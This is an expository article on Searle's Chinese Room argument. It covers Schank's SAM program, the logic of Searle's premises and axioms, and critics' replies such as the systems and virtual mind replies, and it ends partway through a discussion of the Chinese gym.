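# Searle's Chinese Room argument and the charge that it arbitrarily favours biological systems

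## The claim Searle attacked and the room he imagined

The Chinese Room argument opposes the view that a computer could understand language, or have any other mental state, simply by running the right program. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), John Searle (1932–2025), a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, imagined himself in a room, following instructions for manipulating Chinese characters he could not read and producing replies that could pass for a Chinese speaker's. He argued that he would understand no Chinese, and neither would a computer that did the same thing. Searle accepted that machines can think, since he counted human beings as machines, but he denied that a program could be what makes them think. He also held that anything with a mind must have causal powers equal to those of a brain. This started a second dispute, in which critics accuse him of granting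 minds to brains and denying them to computers solely because of what they are made of.

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with comments from 27 researchers and Searle's replies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Pat Hayes, a computer scientist, had by 1991 offered a definition of cognitive science on which the whole field was a continuing attempt to prove Searle wrong.

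### Stories about restaurants

Searle had in mind the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale University, who in the 1970s were writing programs that answered questions about short stories, including questions whose answers the stories did not state. People answer such questions all the time. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. In another, the man is very pleased with his hamburger and gives the waitress a large tip before he pays. A reader who is asked whether the man ate the hamburger will answer no in the first case and yes in the second, although neither story mentions eating.

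Schank and Robert Abelson explained this ability by supposing that people carry scripts in their heads. A script is a stock description of a familiar situation that lists the usual events in order. The restaurant script consists of going in, sitting down, reading the menu, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. A storyteller can mention a few of these events and leave the reader to supply the rest. The Yale group's program SAM (Script Applier Mechanism) had a restaurant script in its memory. In *What Makes SAM Run?*, Wendy Lehnert describes how it processed a story in which John goes to a restaurant, gets a menu from the hostess, orders lobster, is served quickly, leaves a large tip and goes. When asked what John ate, SAM printed "Lobster". It also identified John as the person who paid the bill, and it printed "Probably" when asked whether he enjoyed the lobster.

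SAM produced these answers in a fairly simple way. It matched each sentence of the story to an event in the script, then filled the gaps with the events that normally come in between. For many "why" questions it used a small tree of goals with three levels. Eating was at the top. The middle level contained, in order, going to the restaurant, taking a seat, ordering, paying and leaving. The bottom level contained minor acts such as getting a menu. To explain a minor act, the program gave the next goal on the middle level (the hostess gave John a menu so that he could order). To explain a middle-level goal, it gave the top goal (John went to the restaurant so that he could eat) or, if eating was already over, the next middle-level goal (he paid so that he could leave).

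SAM could do little outside the script. Lehnert gives the example of a waiter who drops a hamburger on the floor on his way from the kitchen, after which John eats it. Most people would guess that John did not know. No restaurant script contains that explanation, and Lehnert considered the general problem far from solved. SAM could, however, handle a story close to Searle's burnt hamburger example. *Understanding Connected Text*, a set of university teaching slides, reproduces a run in which John's hamburger comes burnt and he leaves. SAM answered that he did not eat it because it was overdone and did not pay because he was angry.

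### Strong AI and weak AI

Schank and Abelson wrote in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975) that SAM "is capable of using scripts to understand". In *Plans*, a chapter of their 1977 book, they added that if the basic elements of all stories were scripts, SAM "would be capable of understanding any story for which it had the knowledge". One can read "understand" here as researchers' shorthand, but Searle was criticising people who meant it literally. On his account, they claimed that the machine really does understand the story, and that what the machine and its program do explains how human beings understand it. He added in a note that he was not saying Schank himself held either view.

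The claim about explanation had some support from psychology. Starting from script theory, Bower, Black and Turner (1979) ran experiments on how people organise their knowledge of routine activities. They pointed out that human readers, too, can tell whether John ate, and what, from a brief text that only implies it. But evidence that people use scripts is not evidence that anything that uses a script understands.

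Searle generalised both claims into a position he called Strong AI, which holds that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind". On this view, the computer literally understands and has other mental states because of its program, and the program thereby explains human cognition. Weak AI holds only that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, which lets researchers state and test their hypotheses more exactly. Searle had no objection to weak AI. The quality of Schank's programs did not matter to him either, since he thought the same argument would apply to any computer simulation of human mental life. "Strong" does not describe how well a machine performs. Even if a computer could converse better than any person, Strong AI would be false if the computer had no understanding or had it for some reason other than its program.

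A program is a list of instructions so exact that carrying them out takes no judgement, like the schoolbook method of long addition. A physical system that goes through the steps *implements* the program (Searle usually writes "instantiates"), and a child with a pencil and an electronic circuit can both implement long addition. The instructions apply to formal symbols, where "formal" means only that the symbols can be identified by their shape. A typesetter who knows no Greek can still pick out every λ on a page. Syntax is the shapes of symbols together with the rules for handling them by shape alone, such as "set a μ after every λ". Semantics is what symbols or thoughts mean or refer to. The numeral "4", for example, stands for the number four. Searle complains that if someone types "2 plus 2 equals?" into a computer, it will print "4" but have no idea that "4" means four.

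*Intentionality* is a technical word and has no special connection with intending to do things. It is the property of being about something. A belief that it is raining is about the rain, whereas a vague anxiety with no object is about nothing and so lacks intentionality. (A printed sentence is about something too, but in Searle's view only because people use it and read it that way.)

Strong AI draws its appeal from functionalism, a wider theory of mind that defines a mental state by its causal role and not by the material that plays the role. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to a doorstop, which can be wood, iron or a bag of sand, because anything that holds the door counts. A functionalist might say that pain is, roughly, whatever state results from injury and causes wincing and a wish for it to stop. In humans, some state of the nervous system plays that role. If some other state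 played it in an extraterrestrial with no neurons, the extraterrestrial would be in pain too. Functionalism therefore allows minds to be made of many materials.

Computationalism is the form of functionalism on which the role that matters is a computation. On this view, when someone adds 27 and 15 in their head, the sequence of steps, such as carrying the one, makes the process a case of adding, and a silicon chip that took the same steps would be adding in the same sense. Applying this view to belief and understanding gives the slogan Searle set out to refute, that the mind is to the brain as the program is to the hardware. Many kinds of hardware could run the same program. Engineers could in principle build a computer out of water pipes and valves, and critics of computationalism were already asking whether anyone could believe that such a computer felt pain.

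### The man in the room

Searle proposed to test a theory of mind by asking what it would be like if one's own mind worked as the theory describes. So he imagined himself in the computer's place. He knew no Chinese, and was not even confident that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. In this report, "the operator" means the person in this position.

The operator sits in a locked room. People outside give him a large batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those of the first. A third batch comes with English instructions that connect it to the earlier two and tell him which Chinese shapes to hand back in response to which shapes in the new batch. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, the shapes he hands back answers, and the English rules the program,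 but the operator never hears these names. The procedure is the same as in Schank's machines, with a man in place of the hardware. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* names SAM as the program Searle had in mind.

Searle then supposes that the operator becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody who reads his answers can tell them from a native speaker's. He would then pass the Turing test for Chinese. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that if a computer can pass for a human in typed conversation, people should count it as intelligent.

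In the original version, the people outside also send in stories and questions in English, a detail that Searle's short 1999 summary leaves out. The operator answers these as any English speaker would. To a reader outside, his English and Chinese answers are equally good. But he knows that the English story is about a restaurant and a hamburger, while all he knows about the Chinese is which squiggle goes after another.

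Searle concluded that the operator understands nothing of the Chinese stories, and that Schank's computer understands nothing of any story, because the computer has nothing that the operator lacks. He argued that the program also fails to explain human understanding, since it can run without producing any understanding. He conceded that a program might still be part of what goes on when people understand English, but saw no reason to believe it. Some of the AI researchers he presented the example to objected that understanding comes in degrees. Searle agreed, saying that he understood stories in English, less well in French, even less in German, and not at all in Chinese. The operator doesn't understand Chinese at all either, and the argument requires only a clear case of no understanding.

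### A rule book with four rules

It may seem odd that anyone could answer questions about a story without knowing what it is about. A toy version makes it less so. Let the first batch be a strip of paper with four shapes on it:

◇ ▽ ● ★

The operator also has this rule book:

1. If the second strip has no ✚ on it, copy onto it every shape from the first strip that it lacks.
2. If the second strip has a ✚ on it, copy nothing.
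3. When a third strip arrives, look for its first shape on the second strip. If you find it, hand out □.
4. If you do not find it, hand out ■.

Suppose the second strip reads ◇ ▽ ✚ and the third reads ● ※. There is a ✚, so the operator copies nothing. He looks for ● on the second strip, does not find it, and hands out ■. On another day the second strip reads ◇ ▽ ◐ ★ and the third is the same as before. There is no ✚, and the one shape missing from the second strip is ●, so he copies it. He then looks for ●, finds it, and hands out □.

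The people outside have a key. For them ◇ means that a man enters a restaurant, ▽ that he orders a hamburger, ● that he eats it, ★ that he pays, ✚ that the hamburger is burned, and ◐ that the man is pleased with it. The sign ※ marks a question, the white square means "yes", and the black square means "no". The operator has therefore answered correctly about both of Searle's hamburgers. In the second case he supplied an event that the story left out, much as SAM did with the lobster.

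He could not have worked out the key from the rules, because they fit other keys just as well. If ◇ means arriving at a station, ▽ buying a ticket, ● boarding the train, ★ getting off at the other end, ✚ a cancelled train and ◐ a punctual one, the same four rules give correct answers about whether a traveller boarded.

Four rules would not fool anyone for long. A book that could carry on a conversation in Chinese would be enormous, and would need rules for keeping track of a great deal from one question to the next. Searle contends that the longer book would contain only more rules of the same kind, and his critics dispute this.

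### Forerunners

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes precursors to Searle's thought experiment. In section 17 of his *Monadology*, Gottfried Leibniz imagined a machine that could think and perceive, enlarged so that a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing on other parts, but nothing that explained a perception. In 1948 Turing described a "paper machine", a program written in ordinary language for a person to carry out by hand. He wrote one for chess that a person could follow without knowing the game.

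In "The Game", a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich (writing as A. Dneprov), 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours doing small calculations on binary numbers and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. In 1978, Ned Block imagined the people of China telephoning one another in the same pattern as neurons signal one another in a brain. He doubted that the nation could be in pain if no one in it felt any.

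In Searle's version, unlike the earlier ones, the operator performs every step himself and then reports whether he understands the Chinese. He can tell what he is missing because he has been reading the other stories in English. Leibniz's visitor can only describe what he sees when he inspects the machine from outside. Block's callers and Dneprov's students each carry out a small part of the process, so it is not surprising if none of them has the pain or understands the Portuguese. Turing's chess operator carries out the whole program alone and could have reported that he had no idea he was playing chess, but Turing was not using him to argue that machines lack understanding.

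## The premises and conclusions of the argument, and where the brain enters

Searle published several versions of the argument, with different premises. Whether it favours biology depends on which of its steps use facts about brains. The step that rejects strong AI uses none. Searle introduces brains afterwards, when he says what a thing would need to have a mind.

### The argument in three lines

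The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the shortest version, which stays close to the story of the room:

1. If strong AI is true, some program for Chinese gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it.
2. Searle could run that program and still not understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

This is a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that assumes a claim and derives something false from it. If strong AI were true, the operator would understand Chinese once he ran the right program. He does not, so strong AI is false. The first premise only states what strong AI claims, so the thought experiment has to support the second, that the operator does not understand Chinese. It must do so for every program, because otherwise a defender of strong AI could say that Searle had chosen the wrong one. Searle therefore lets the operator have "any formal program you like".

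None of the three lines mentions brains. The operator has one, but nothing depends on it. A Martian with no neurons could take his place, provided that it could follow the rules and tell whether it understood the symbols. (Many critics object that the operator is only a part of the system that runs the program.)

### What "sufficient" and "by itself" mean

One thing is sufficient for another if it guarantees it. For example, being a square is sufficient for having four sides. A single possible case in which the guarantee fails shows that something is not sufficient. Being a vertebrate is not sufficient for being able to fly, because horses are vertebrates and cannot fly, although some vertebrates, such as pigeons, can.

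In the same way, "running a program is not sufficient for understanding" is compatible with some things both running programs and understanding. Searle thinks human beings are an example. On his view, almost anything, including a brain, runs some program under some description. The words "by itself" mean that the program alone does not guarantee understanding, though something else in the system may.

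According to Searle, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), defenders of strong AI claim that a computer with the right program must be thinking, not just that it might be, because there is nothing more to thinking than running the program. One possible system that runs the program without understanding would refute this claim, and Searle offers the operator as that system.

### The five propositions of 1980

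The abstract of Searle's original article contains a longer argument, with five numbered propositions. In slightly simplified wording they are:

1. In human beings and animals, the brain produces intentionality through its causal features.
2. Running a program is never by itself sufficient for intentionality.
3. The brain does not produce intentionality by running a program.
4. Anything able to produce intentionality must have causal powers equal to those of the brain.
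5. Nobody could create intentionality artificially just by designing programs. They would have to duplicate the causal powers of the human brain.

Searle presents proposition 1 as an empirical fact. He explains that it means only that certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality, not that they are necessary. Similarly, a match is sufficient to light a candle (given a wick and some air) but not necessary, because a lighter also works.

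Proposition 2 is the one the article sets out to prove, and the room is the proof. It contains no fact about brains.

Searle calls proposition 3 a strict logical consequence of 1 and 2. Proposition 1 supplies the premise that the brain produces intentionality. If it did so just by running a program, then running that program would be enough for intentionality, which would contradict proposition 2. The conclusion follows only with the word "just", because propositions 1 and 2 allow that a brain might produce intentionality partly by running a program and partly by doing something else. In 1990 Searle worded the conclusion more carefully, saying that brains cannot produce minds "solely" by running a program.

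Proposition 4 is supposed to follow trivially from proposition 1. It does if "equal causal powers" means only the power to produce intentionality, but the phrase can easily suggest more.

Proposition 5 makes two claims. The first, that designing programs is not enough to create an artificial mind, follows from proposition 2 alone. The second, that such a mind would need the causal powers of the brain, follows from proposition 4 and therefore depends on proposition 1. Someone who knew nothing about brains could accept the first claim and have no opinion on the second.

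### The axioms

Searle later rewrote the argument as a derivation from axioms, which he presented in his 1984 book *Minds, Brains and Science* and again in 1990. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the wording and order of the premises vary a little between presentations. The 1990 version has four axioms and four conclusions, shown in the table beside the 1980 propositions.

| Claim | 1980 | 1990 | Support | Uses a fact about brains? |
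|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs are formal (syntactic) | – | Axiom 1 | What a program is | No |
| Human minds have mental contents (semantics) | – | Axiom 2 | Common knowledge | No |
| Syntax by itself is not sufficient for semantics | – | Axiom 3 | The room, or definition | No |
| Programs are not sufficient for minds | 2 | Conclusion 1 | The room (1980); axioms 1 to 3 (1990) | No |
| Brains cause minds | 1 | Axiom 4 | Observation | Yes |
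| Anything else that causes minds needs causal powers at least equivalent to a brain's | 4 | Conclusion 2 | Brains cause minds | Yes |
| An artificial brain would have to duplicate those powers, and could not do so just by running a program | 5 | Conclusion 3 | Conclusions 1 and 2 | Yes, for what it must duplicate |
| Brains do not produce minds solely by running a program | 3 | Conclusion 4 | Conclusion 1 and axiom 4 | Yes |

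(Searle's third axiom and first conclusion say "neither constitutive of nor sufficient for". The extra words deny that meaning consists in syntax, or a mind in a program.)

In 1980 Searle supported Conclusion 1 with the room alone, but he now derives it from three axioms. A program consists of rules for handling symbols by shape. Minds have thoughts that are about things. Handling symbols by shape does not guarantee thoughts about anything, so running a program does not guarantee a mind. The second axiom mentions human minds, while the conclusion covers minds in general. This difference does not weaken the argument against strong AI, because strong AI is the view that computers understand in the same sense as people. The word "human" does not make the argument depend on the brain either. René Descartes, who believed that the mind was an immaterial substance, could have accepted all three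 axioms and the conclusion.

With the premise "brains cause minds", Searle turns from programs to the physical causes of thought. He gives the example of thirst. A peptide called angiotensin II acts on the hypothalamus, and the resulting neuronal activity there causes at least some kinds of thirst. He infers that any other system that causes minds must have causal powers at least equivalent to those of brains. Similarly, he says, an electric engine that drives a car as fast as a petrol engine must have at least the same power output. The comparison allows for a different mechanism, and Searle says explicitly that he is not claiming that only biological systems can think.

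Searle sometimes claims more than he derives. In 1980 he described computers built from stones and toilet paper or from water pipes, and said that these materials "are the wrong kind of stuff to have intentionality in the first place". That does not follow from any of the five propositions. It would follow with the added premise that stones and water pipes lack the powers by which brains produce intentionality, but knowing whether that premise is true would require knowing what those powers are.

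### Whether the room proves the third axiom

Searle introduces his third axiom as the point that the Chinese room demonstrated, then says that at one level it is true by definition. When the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland objected in the same issue of *Scientific American* that he was assuming what he had to prove, he replied that he took the axiom to be a logical truth. If so, the room only illustrates it, and criticising the story of the room does not refute the axiom.

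The definitions of syntax and semantics show only that shape and meaning are different things, but one thing can guarantee another that has a different definition. "Having equal sides" does not mean the same as "having equal angles", yet every triangle with equal sides has equal angles. Searle needs an argument to show that syntax does not similarly guarantee semantics.

Searle gives two arguments for the axiom that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. The first is the room, in which the operator has all the syntax but, Searle says, does not understand what the Chinese means. The second does not depend on what the operator understands. Suppose the operator decides to treat the symbols as moves in a game of chess, while a woman looking in through the window reads them as predictions about the stock market. Searle asks which meaning the system has now. The shapes and the rules do not favour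 any of the three readings, just as four simple rules could serve equally well for questions about hamburgers or about trains. This supports the axiom if a program consists only of shapes and rules, but many critics deny that it does.

### Hauser's criticism

The philosopher Larry Hauser thinks that the derivation fails even if one grants the third axiom. Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, first translates it into ordinary logic:

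1. All programs are formal.
2. All minds have semantics.
3. Not everything formal has semantics.
4. Therefore not all programs are minds.

This is invalid, because the formal things that lack semantics might not be programs. In an argument of the same form, all poodles are dogs, all curly-haired animals have hair, and not all dogs have hair (some breeds are hairless), but it does not follow that some poodles lack curly hair. Hauser's example of something formal without semantics is the kind of uninterpreted symbol system taught in logic classes, and the existence of such systems does not show that any programs lack semantics.

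One can repair the argument by strengthening the third line to "no formal property guarantees semantics". If being a program is a formal property, then being a program does not guarantee semantics, or a mind. Hauser agrees that this is valid, but now he denies that being a program, in the relevant sense, is a formal property. Nobody thinks that a program stored on a disk is thinking, so the candidates for thought are running programs. Since a stored program has the same syntax as a running one, a running program must be more than its syntax.

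Hauser also points out that Searle could have argued without the third axiom. If the room shows that running a program is not sufficient for semantics, Searle needs only the premise that minds have semantics to conclude that running a program is not sufficient for a mind. Hauser suspects that Searle keeps both the axiom and the room because each covers a weakness in the other. When critics find a gap in the derivation, the story of the room seems to fill it, and when they question the story, Searle appeals to the axiom as a logical truth.

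The best reply to Hauser is to take his shorter route. The operator carries out the program step by step, so the room is already a case of a running program, and the point about disks does not apply. This leaves a valid argument with one disputable premise, that the program can run without producing any understanding of Chinese. Hauser disputes this too, on the grounds that nobody could follow such a complex program by hand, and that if someone could, it is unclear what the experience would be like. But these objections concern the thought experiment, not the logic. With this reply, Searle can no longer call his conclusion a logical truth, because it is only as secure as the judgement that there is no understanding in the room.

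Hauser has a further complaint that is harder to answer. He says the name "strong AI" tends to run together three claims: that computers could think, that some already do, and that thinking is nothing but running the right program. Searle's argument is directed at the third. If it succeeds, it leaves the other two open, and Hauser believes that even pocket calculators really calculate. In 1990 Searle agreed that he had not tried to prove that a computer cannot think, but in 1980 he had written that Schank's computer, an actual machine, understands nothing of any story. To get from "programs are not sufficient" to this claim, he adds that the computer has nothing that the operator lacks. That is true of the program they share but not of the hardware, since an electronic circuit has many physical properties that a man with a rule book does not. To rule out that these properties produce understanding,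 Searle needs a further premise, something like the claim that no existing computer has the relevant causal powers of a brain. So the case against the computers of 1980 does rely on a fact about brains, although the case against the third claim does not.

### Possible worlds

Because "sufficient" is a claim about every possible case, several philosophers have rebuilt the argument in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. Damper did this in 2006 with a pattern that Roy Sorensen had devised for thought experiments that aim to refute a theory. Mulder and Muller (2023), in *Modal-Logical Reconstructions of Thought Experiments*, describe the result. In words, and with the gaps filled in, it consists of five statements that supposedly cannot all be true:

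1. Strong AI is true.
2. If strong AI is true, then necessarily whatever runs the right program thereby understands Chinese.
3. If that were so and the operator ran the program by hand, he would thereby understand Chinese.
4. It is impossible that he should understand Chinese in this way.
5. It is possible for him to run the program by hand.

Searle rejects statement 1. Anyone who keeps it has to reject one of the others, and critics differ over which one. Those who say the operator would understand Chinese without realising it reject statement 4. Hauser rejects statement 5 because he thinks a person working on paper would be too slow to keep up a conversation, and a person working from memory would make too many mistakes. Those who say the understanding belongs to the whole system rather than the operator reject statement 3.

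Mulder and Muller found a flaw in the pattern. On the standard account, a statement like "if this were so, that would be so" counts as true by default when the "if" clause holds in no possible world similar enough to ours. If the operator could run the program only in some extremely remote world, statement 3 would be true by default, and all five statements could be true together. Mulder and Muller fix this by adding the premise that whatever would follow from something possible is itself possible. Searle loses little by accepting it, since he never meant statement 3 to be true by default.

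Statement 4 is also stronger than it needs to be. To refute strong AI, Searle only has to show that the operator could run the program without understanding Chinese, not that the operator could never understand Chinese by running it. A dispute between Michael Shaffer and Donald Nute depended on the same distinction.

Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, asked why one man's failure to understand should show anything about syntax in general. He imagined a world like ours with one additional law of nature, under which meaning arises wherever syntax is rich enough. The operator's rule book might be too simple for the law to apply. Everything in Searle's story could then be true even if a richer program would produce understanding. Shaffer thought that Searle had to show such a world to be impossible and had given no reason to think it was. He added that our own world might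 be like this.

Nute (2011), in *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids*, answered that Shaffer had read the crucial premise as a stronger claim about possible worlds than it is. Feng (冯 2020), who gives the fullest account of the exchange in *模态版中文屋论证研究* ("On a Modal Version of the Chinese Room Argument"), reports that Nute took "syntax is not sufficient for semantics" to mean that syntax is not always accompanied by meaning, whereas Shaffer had taken it to mean that syntax never is. On Nute's reading, Searle needs only one possible world that has the syntax without the meaning. Another world in which meaning does arise would not refute the premise, just as the existence of pigeons does not refute the claim that being a vertebrate is not sufficient for flight.

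Feng agrees with Nute about the reading but argues that neither Nute nor Shaffer settled whether the premise is true. Nute gave no evidence for it. Shaffer could refute it by showing that the link between syntax and meaning is possibly necessary, because in the usual system of modal logic anything that is possibly necessary is necessary. But describing such a link and finding no contradiction in it is not enough. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Nobody has found a contradiction in the conjecture or in its denial, although one of them must contain one.

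Nute's answer seems right. Shaffer describes his extra law as a law of nature in one world, and such a law can fail in another, so syntax would still not guarantee meaning. But Shaffer's world also shows how little it would take to satisfy many defenders of AI. If our world had such a law, every computer with a rich enough program would understand, even though strong AI would be wrong about what thinking is. Searle can exclude this only if a room running a complete program for Chinese would contain no understanding under our actual laws of nature, and he cannot establish that by logic alone.

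### What Searle left open

Searle complained that critics credited him with claims he had not made. In the articles of 1980 and 1990 he allowed for all of the following:

- **Machines that think.** Brains are machines, and they think.
- **Digital computers that think.** If a digital computer is anything that one can correctly describe as running a program, human beings are digital computers.
- **Artificial brains.** An artificial nervous system with neurons sufficiently like ours would think, because anyone who duplicates the causes can duplicate the effects.
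- **Other materials.** Martians might have minds with brains made of different stuff, and people might one day build a thinking machine from silicon chips or vacuum tubes. Searle compared this to asking whether photosynthesis could work with a chemistry unlike that of chlorophyll. In 1990 he called the matter "up for grabs".
- **Computers that are conscious because of their hardware.** Computers give off heat and make a humming noise, and Searle saw no logical reason why they could not give off consciousness too. He thought the idea scientifically out of the question, but did not claim that the Chinese room refuted it.
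- **Weak AI.** Computer models may be as useful for studying the mind as they are for studying the weather.

Searle held that the argument applied equally to computers that work in parallel, such as networks of simple units that imitate the brain's wiring, because a serial machine can carry out any computation that a parallel one can.

Some AI researchers at Berkeley made what Searle called the many mansions reply. They said he was assuming that AI would always use the computers of the day. They argued that if minds depend on certain causal processes, engineers will eventually build devices that have those processes, and these will be artificial intelligence. Searle had "no objection" to this except that it made strong AI trivial, by redefining it as whatever artificially produces and explains thought. He had attacked a claim precise enough to test, that mental processes are computations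 over formally defined symbols. A device that thought because of some other causal process would not support that claim, and it would be the kind of artificial mind that his fifth proposition describes. He could accept the reply because accepting it means giving up the idea that the program is enough.

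## Does the operator's ignorance show that the whole system understands nothing?

Searle argues that a program for Chinese can run without producing any understanding, because the operator runs one and understands no Chinese. But the operator's answers also depend on a rule book, stores of symbols and a lot of scratch paper. The system that he and these things form might understand Chinese even if he doesn't.

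### The systems reply

Searle called this objection the systems reply. Its defenders agree that the operator does not understand the story. They say that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the symbols, and that the whole system does understand it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Georges Rey likens the operator to a computer's central processor, which carries out the instructions. We don't have to suppose that a processor understands Chinese, any more than a single neuron does.

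Some defenders of the view that the system understands offer only its fluency as a reason. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that a machine that appears able to understand Chinese would have to understand it. Searle answers that these defenders assume what they have to prove, because whether fluent conversation proves understanding is one of the points in dispute.

A stronger version of the objection makes no claim about what the system understands. In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, the philosopher Jack Copeland agrees with Searle that the systems reply begs the question, and he thinks that Schank's program SAM understood nothing. He objects only to Searle's inference from a premise about a man to a conclusion about a system that contains the man. Copeland compares this to arguing that a company has never sold pyjamas to Korea because Bill, who works there as a cleaner, has never sold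 any. The conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow from the premise about Bill.

### Memorising the rule book

Searle answers by putting the whole system inside the operator, who memorizes the rules and symbols and does all the calculations in his head. He can then leave the room and work outdoors. He still does not know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means, and Searle concludes that the system does not know either, because it is now part of him.

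Copeland points out that this answer adds two premises: that the system is part of the operator, and that no part of a person can do what the person cannot. These premises make the argument valid, but Searle gives no reason to believe the second. It is not true in general, since a man's foot can fit into a shoebox even though the man cannot.

Copeland's own counterexample is closer to the Chinese Room. AI researchers kidnap a man, wire his skull to a keyboard and a screen, and imprint a program on a small area of his cortex without harming any of his abilities. The program proves theorems of tense logic, the logic of statements about the past and the future. Although part of the man can now prove these theorems, he cannot, and he does not understand the formulas he sees on the screen.

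Searle could insist that the man can now prove theorems because a part of him can, even if the man denies it. But then the operator might also understand Chinese despite denying it, and Searle's argument relies on that denial being true.

A defender of Searle could also say that the principle holds for understanding even if it fails for other things. On this view, the patch of cortex produces correct proofs as a calculator produces correct sums, without understanding any logic. Copeland's story doesn't rule this out, because anyone who agrees with Searle about programs will say the same about a program that runs on brain tissue. But Copeland is only trying to show that Searle hasn't ruled out understanding in the system, and for that he only has to point out that the principle needs an argument and has none. Searle also can't say that only whole people understand things, since he sees nothing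 odd in the idea that his brain understands English. He compares this to the way both he and his stomach digest pizza. People do digest whatever their stomachs digest, but it is still in question whether they understand whatever a part of them understands.

The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests a better defence of the memorising answer. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with a failing memory who writes things down in a notebook and looks them up when he needs them. If Otto can regain an ability by writing information down, Searle should be able to gain the system's abilities by memorising its books. But the notebook helps Otto remember because he knows what the entries mean, whereas Searle, as the operator, does not know what the Chinese symbols mean. Memorising the books may therefore not give him the system's abilities, just as the man on Copeland's operating table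 still cannot do the tense logic.

Some of Searle's opponents accept the memorising story and say that the man contains two subsystems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. Searle replies that the two are not even remotely alike, because only the English one knows what its words refer to. He adds that the Chinese subsystem is part of the English one, since all it does is follow rules in English. His reply accurately describes what the man knows about the symbols, but it cannot refute his opponents, because they claim that the Chinese subsystem knows something the man does not.

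### Stomachs and thermostats

Searle also argues that the systems reply would absurdly attribute minds to things that have none. His opponents credit the system with understanding because it has the right inputs and outputs and a program in between. But a stomach can also be described as processing information and running any number of programs, and nobody thinks it understands anything. Searle rejects the objection that the room takes in information while the stomach takes in food. He answers that the Chinese is information only to people outside the room, not to the operator, and that those people could treat the contents of a stomach as information too.

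John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had written that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". Searle asked his readers to consider what it would take for a thermostat to have real beliefs, which could be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or rational. He thought that a science of the mind has to explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers, and that a theory on which thermostats literally have beliefs is false.

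Searle's stomach objection works against anyone who thinks that all information processing is understanding. Strong AI is the narrower view that running the right program is enough for understanding, so its defenders can deny that stomachs understand stories because stomachs run the wrong programs. To answer this, Searle needs his further suggestion that outsiders can interpret a stomach's inputs and outputs however they like. If that were all it took to run a program, a stomach would be running the program for Chinese as soon as someone described it that way. So the objection succeeds against strong AI only if observers are free to decide which program a physical thing is running, and many of Searle's critics deny that they are.

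### One program, two speakers

Marvin Minsky, and separately Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, proposed a different reply in comments published with Searle's 1980 article. On this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the virtual mind reply, the running program creates a new mind, and that mind understands Chinese, rather than the operator or the whole system. The encyclopedia compares such minds to characters in a video game. A console can run a clever character and a stupid one at the same time, and neither character's intelligence is a trait of the console. Tim Maudlin took up the suggestion in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) and wrote that Searle had done nothing to rule out "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities", or separate minds in one place.

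David Cole, who also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's article, developed the reply most fully. He points out that Searle leaves the conversation vague. Schank's programs answered a few questions about what other people did in restaurants, but a program that could pass for a person in any conversation would also have to answer questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers might describe a tall woman in Chengdu who had noodles, while the operator is a short man in California who had toast. His memories, opinions and character do not affect the answers. Cole infers that if anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than the operator, so the operator's failure to understand them does not show that no one does.

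Cole then imagines a single program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese answers express one set of memories and beliefs and the Korean answers express another, and each speaker denies knowing the other's language. If both speakers have minds, those minds are different, since one mind cannot both know Chinese and not know it. The two minds cannot both be identical to the operator, or both be identical to the system, because there is only one of each. Cole concludes that minds are more abstract than the physical systems that realise them.

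Defenders of the virtual mind reply can also use this to answer the memorising story. Cole and Ned Block both say that an operator who memorised the program would resemble a case of multiple personality, with one person who speaks only English and another who speaks only Chinese in the same head. We could infer nothing about the Chinese speaker from the English speaker's ignorance.

Cole's example shows what would follow if the program created minds, but not that it creates any. A novelist can write letters from two characters who share no language and no memories without creating two more people. Cole could reply that the novelist understands both sets of letters, but the operator understands neither set of answers, so the intelligence in the answers must come from somewhere else. That is true, but it may come from the programmers, who presumably knew Chinese and Korean when they wrote the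 rules.

### Defences of Searle

The psychologist Stevan Harnad thinks that people find virtual minds in computers by reading too much into them. His *Lost in the Hermeneutic Hall of Mirrors* (1990) describes someone who projects an interpretation onto tea leaves or a dream and, when asked to justify it, just offers more of the same interpretation. Similarly, Cole's two speakers might be only what Chinese and Korean readers read into the operator's squiggles. This is a good answer to anyone whose only evidence for a virtual mind is that its answers make sense. It does not show that there is no such mind, because people can defend a true interpretation badly.

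The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose bases his defence on a larger version of the room. In 1990 Searle had imagined a "Chinese gym", a hall full of men who speak only English, each of whom does the work of a unit or connection in an artificial neural network. In Copeland's more detailed version, the men pass each other green tokens for signals that excite a unit and red tokens for signals that inhibit it. Each man has a list of whom to give tokens to and how many, and he changes it when a trainer shouts corrections. No one in the gym learns Chinese, and Searle thinks the gym as a whole does not learn it either. Copeland finds the leap from part to whole even more obvious here than in the room.

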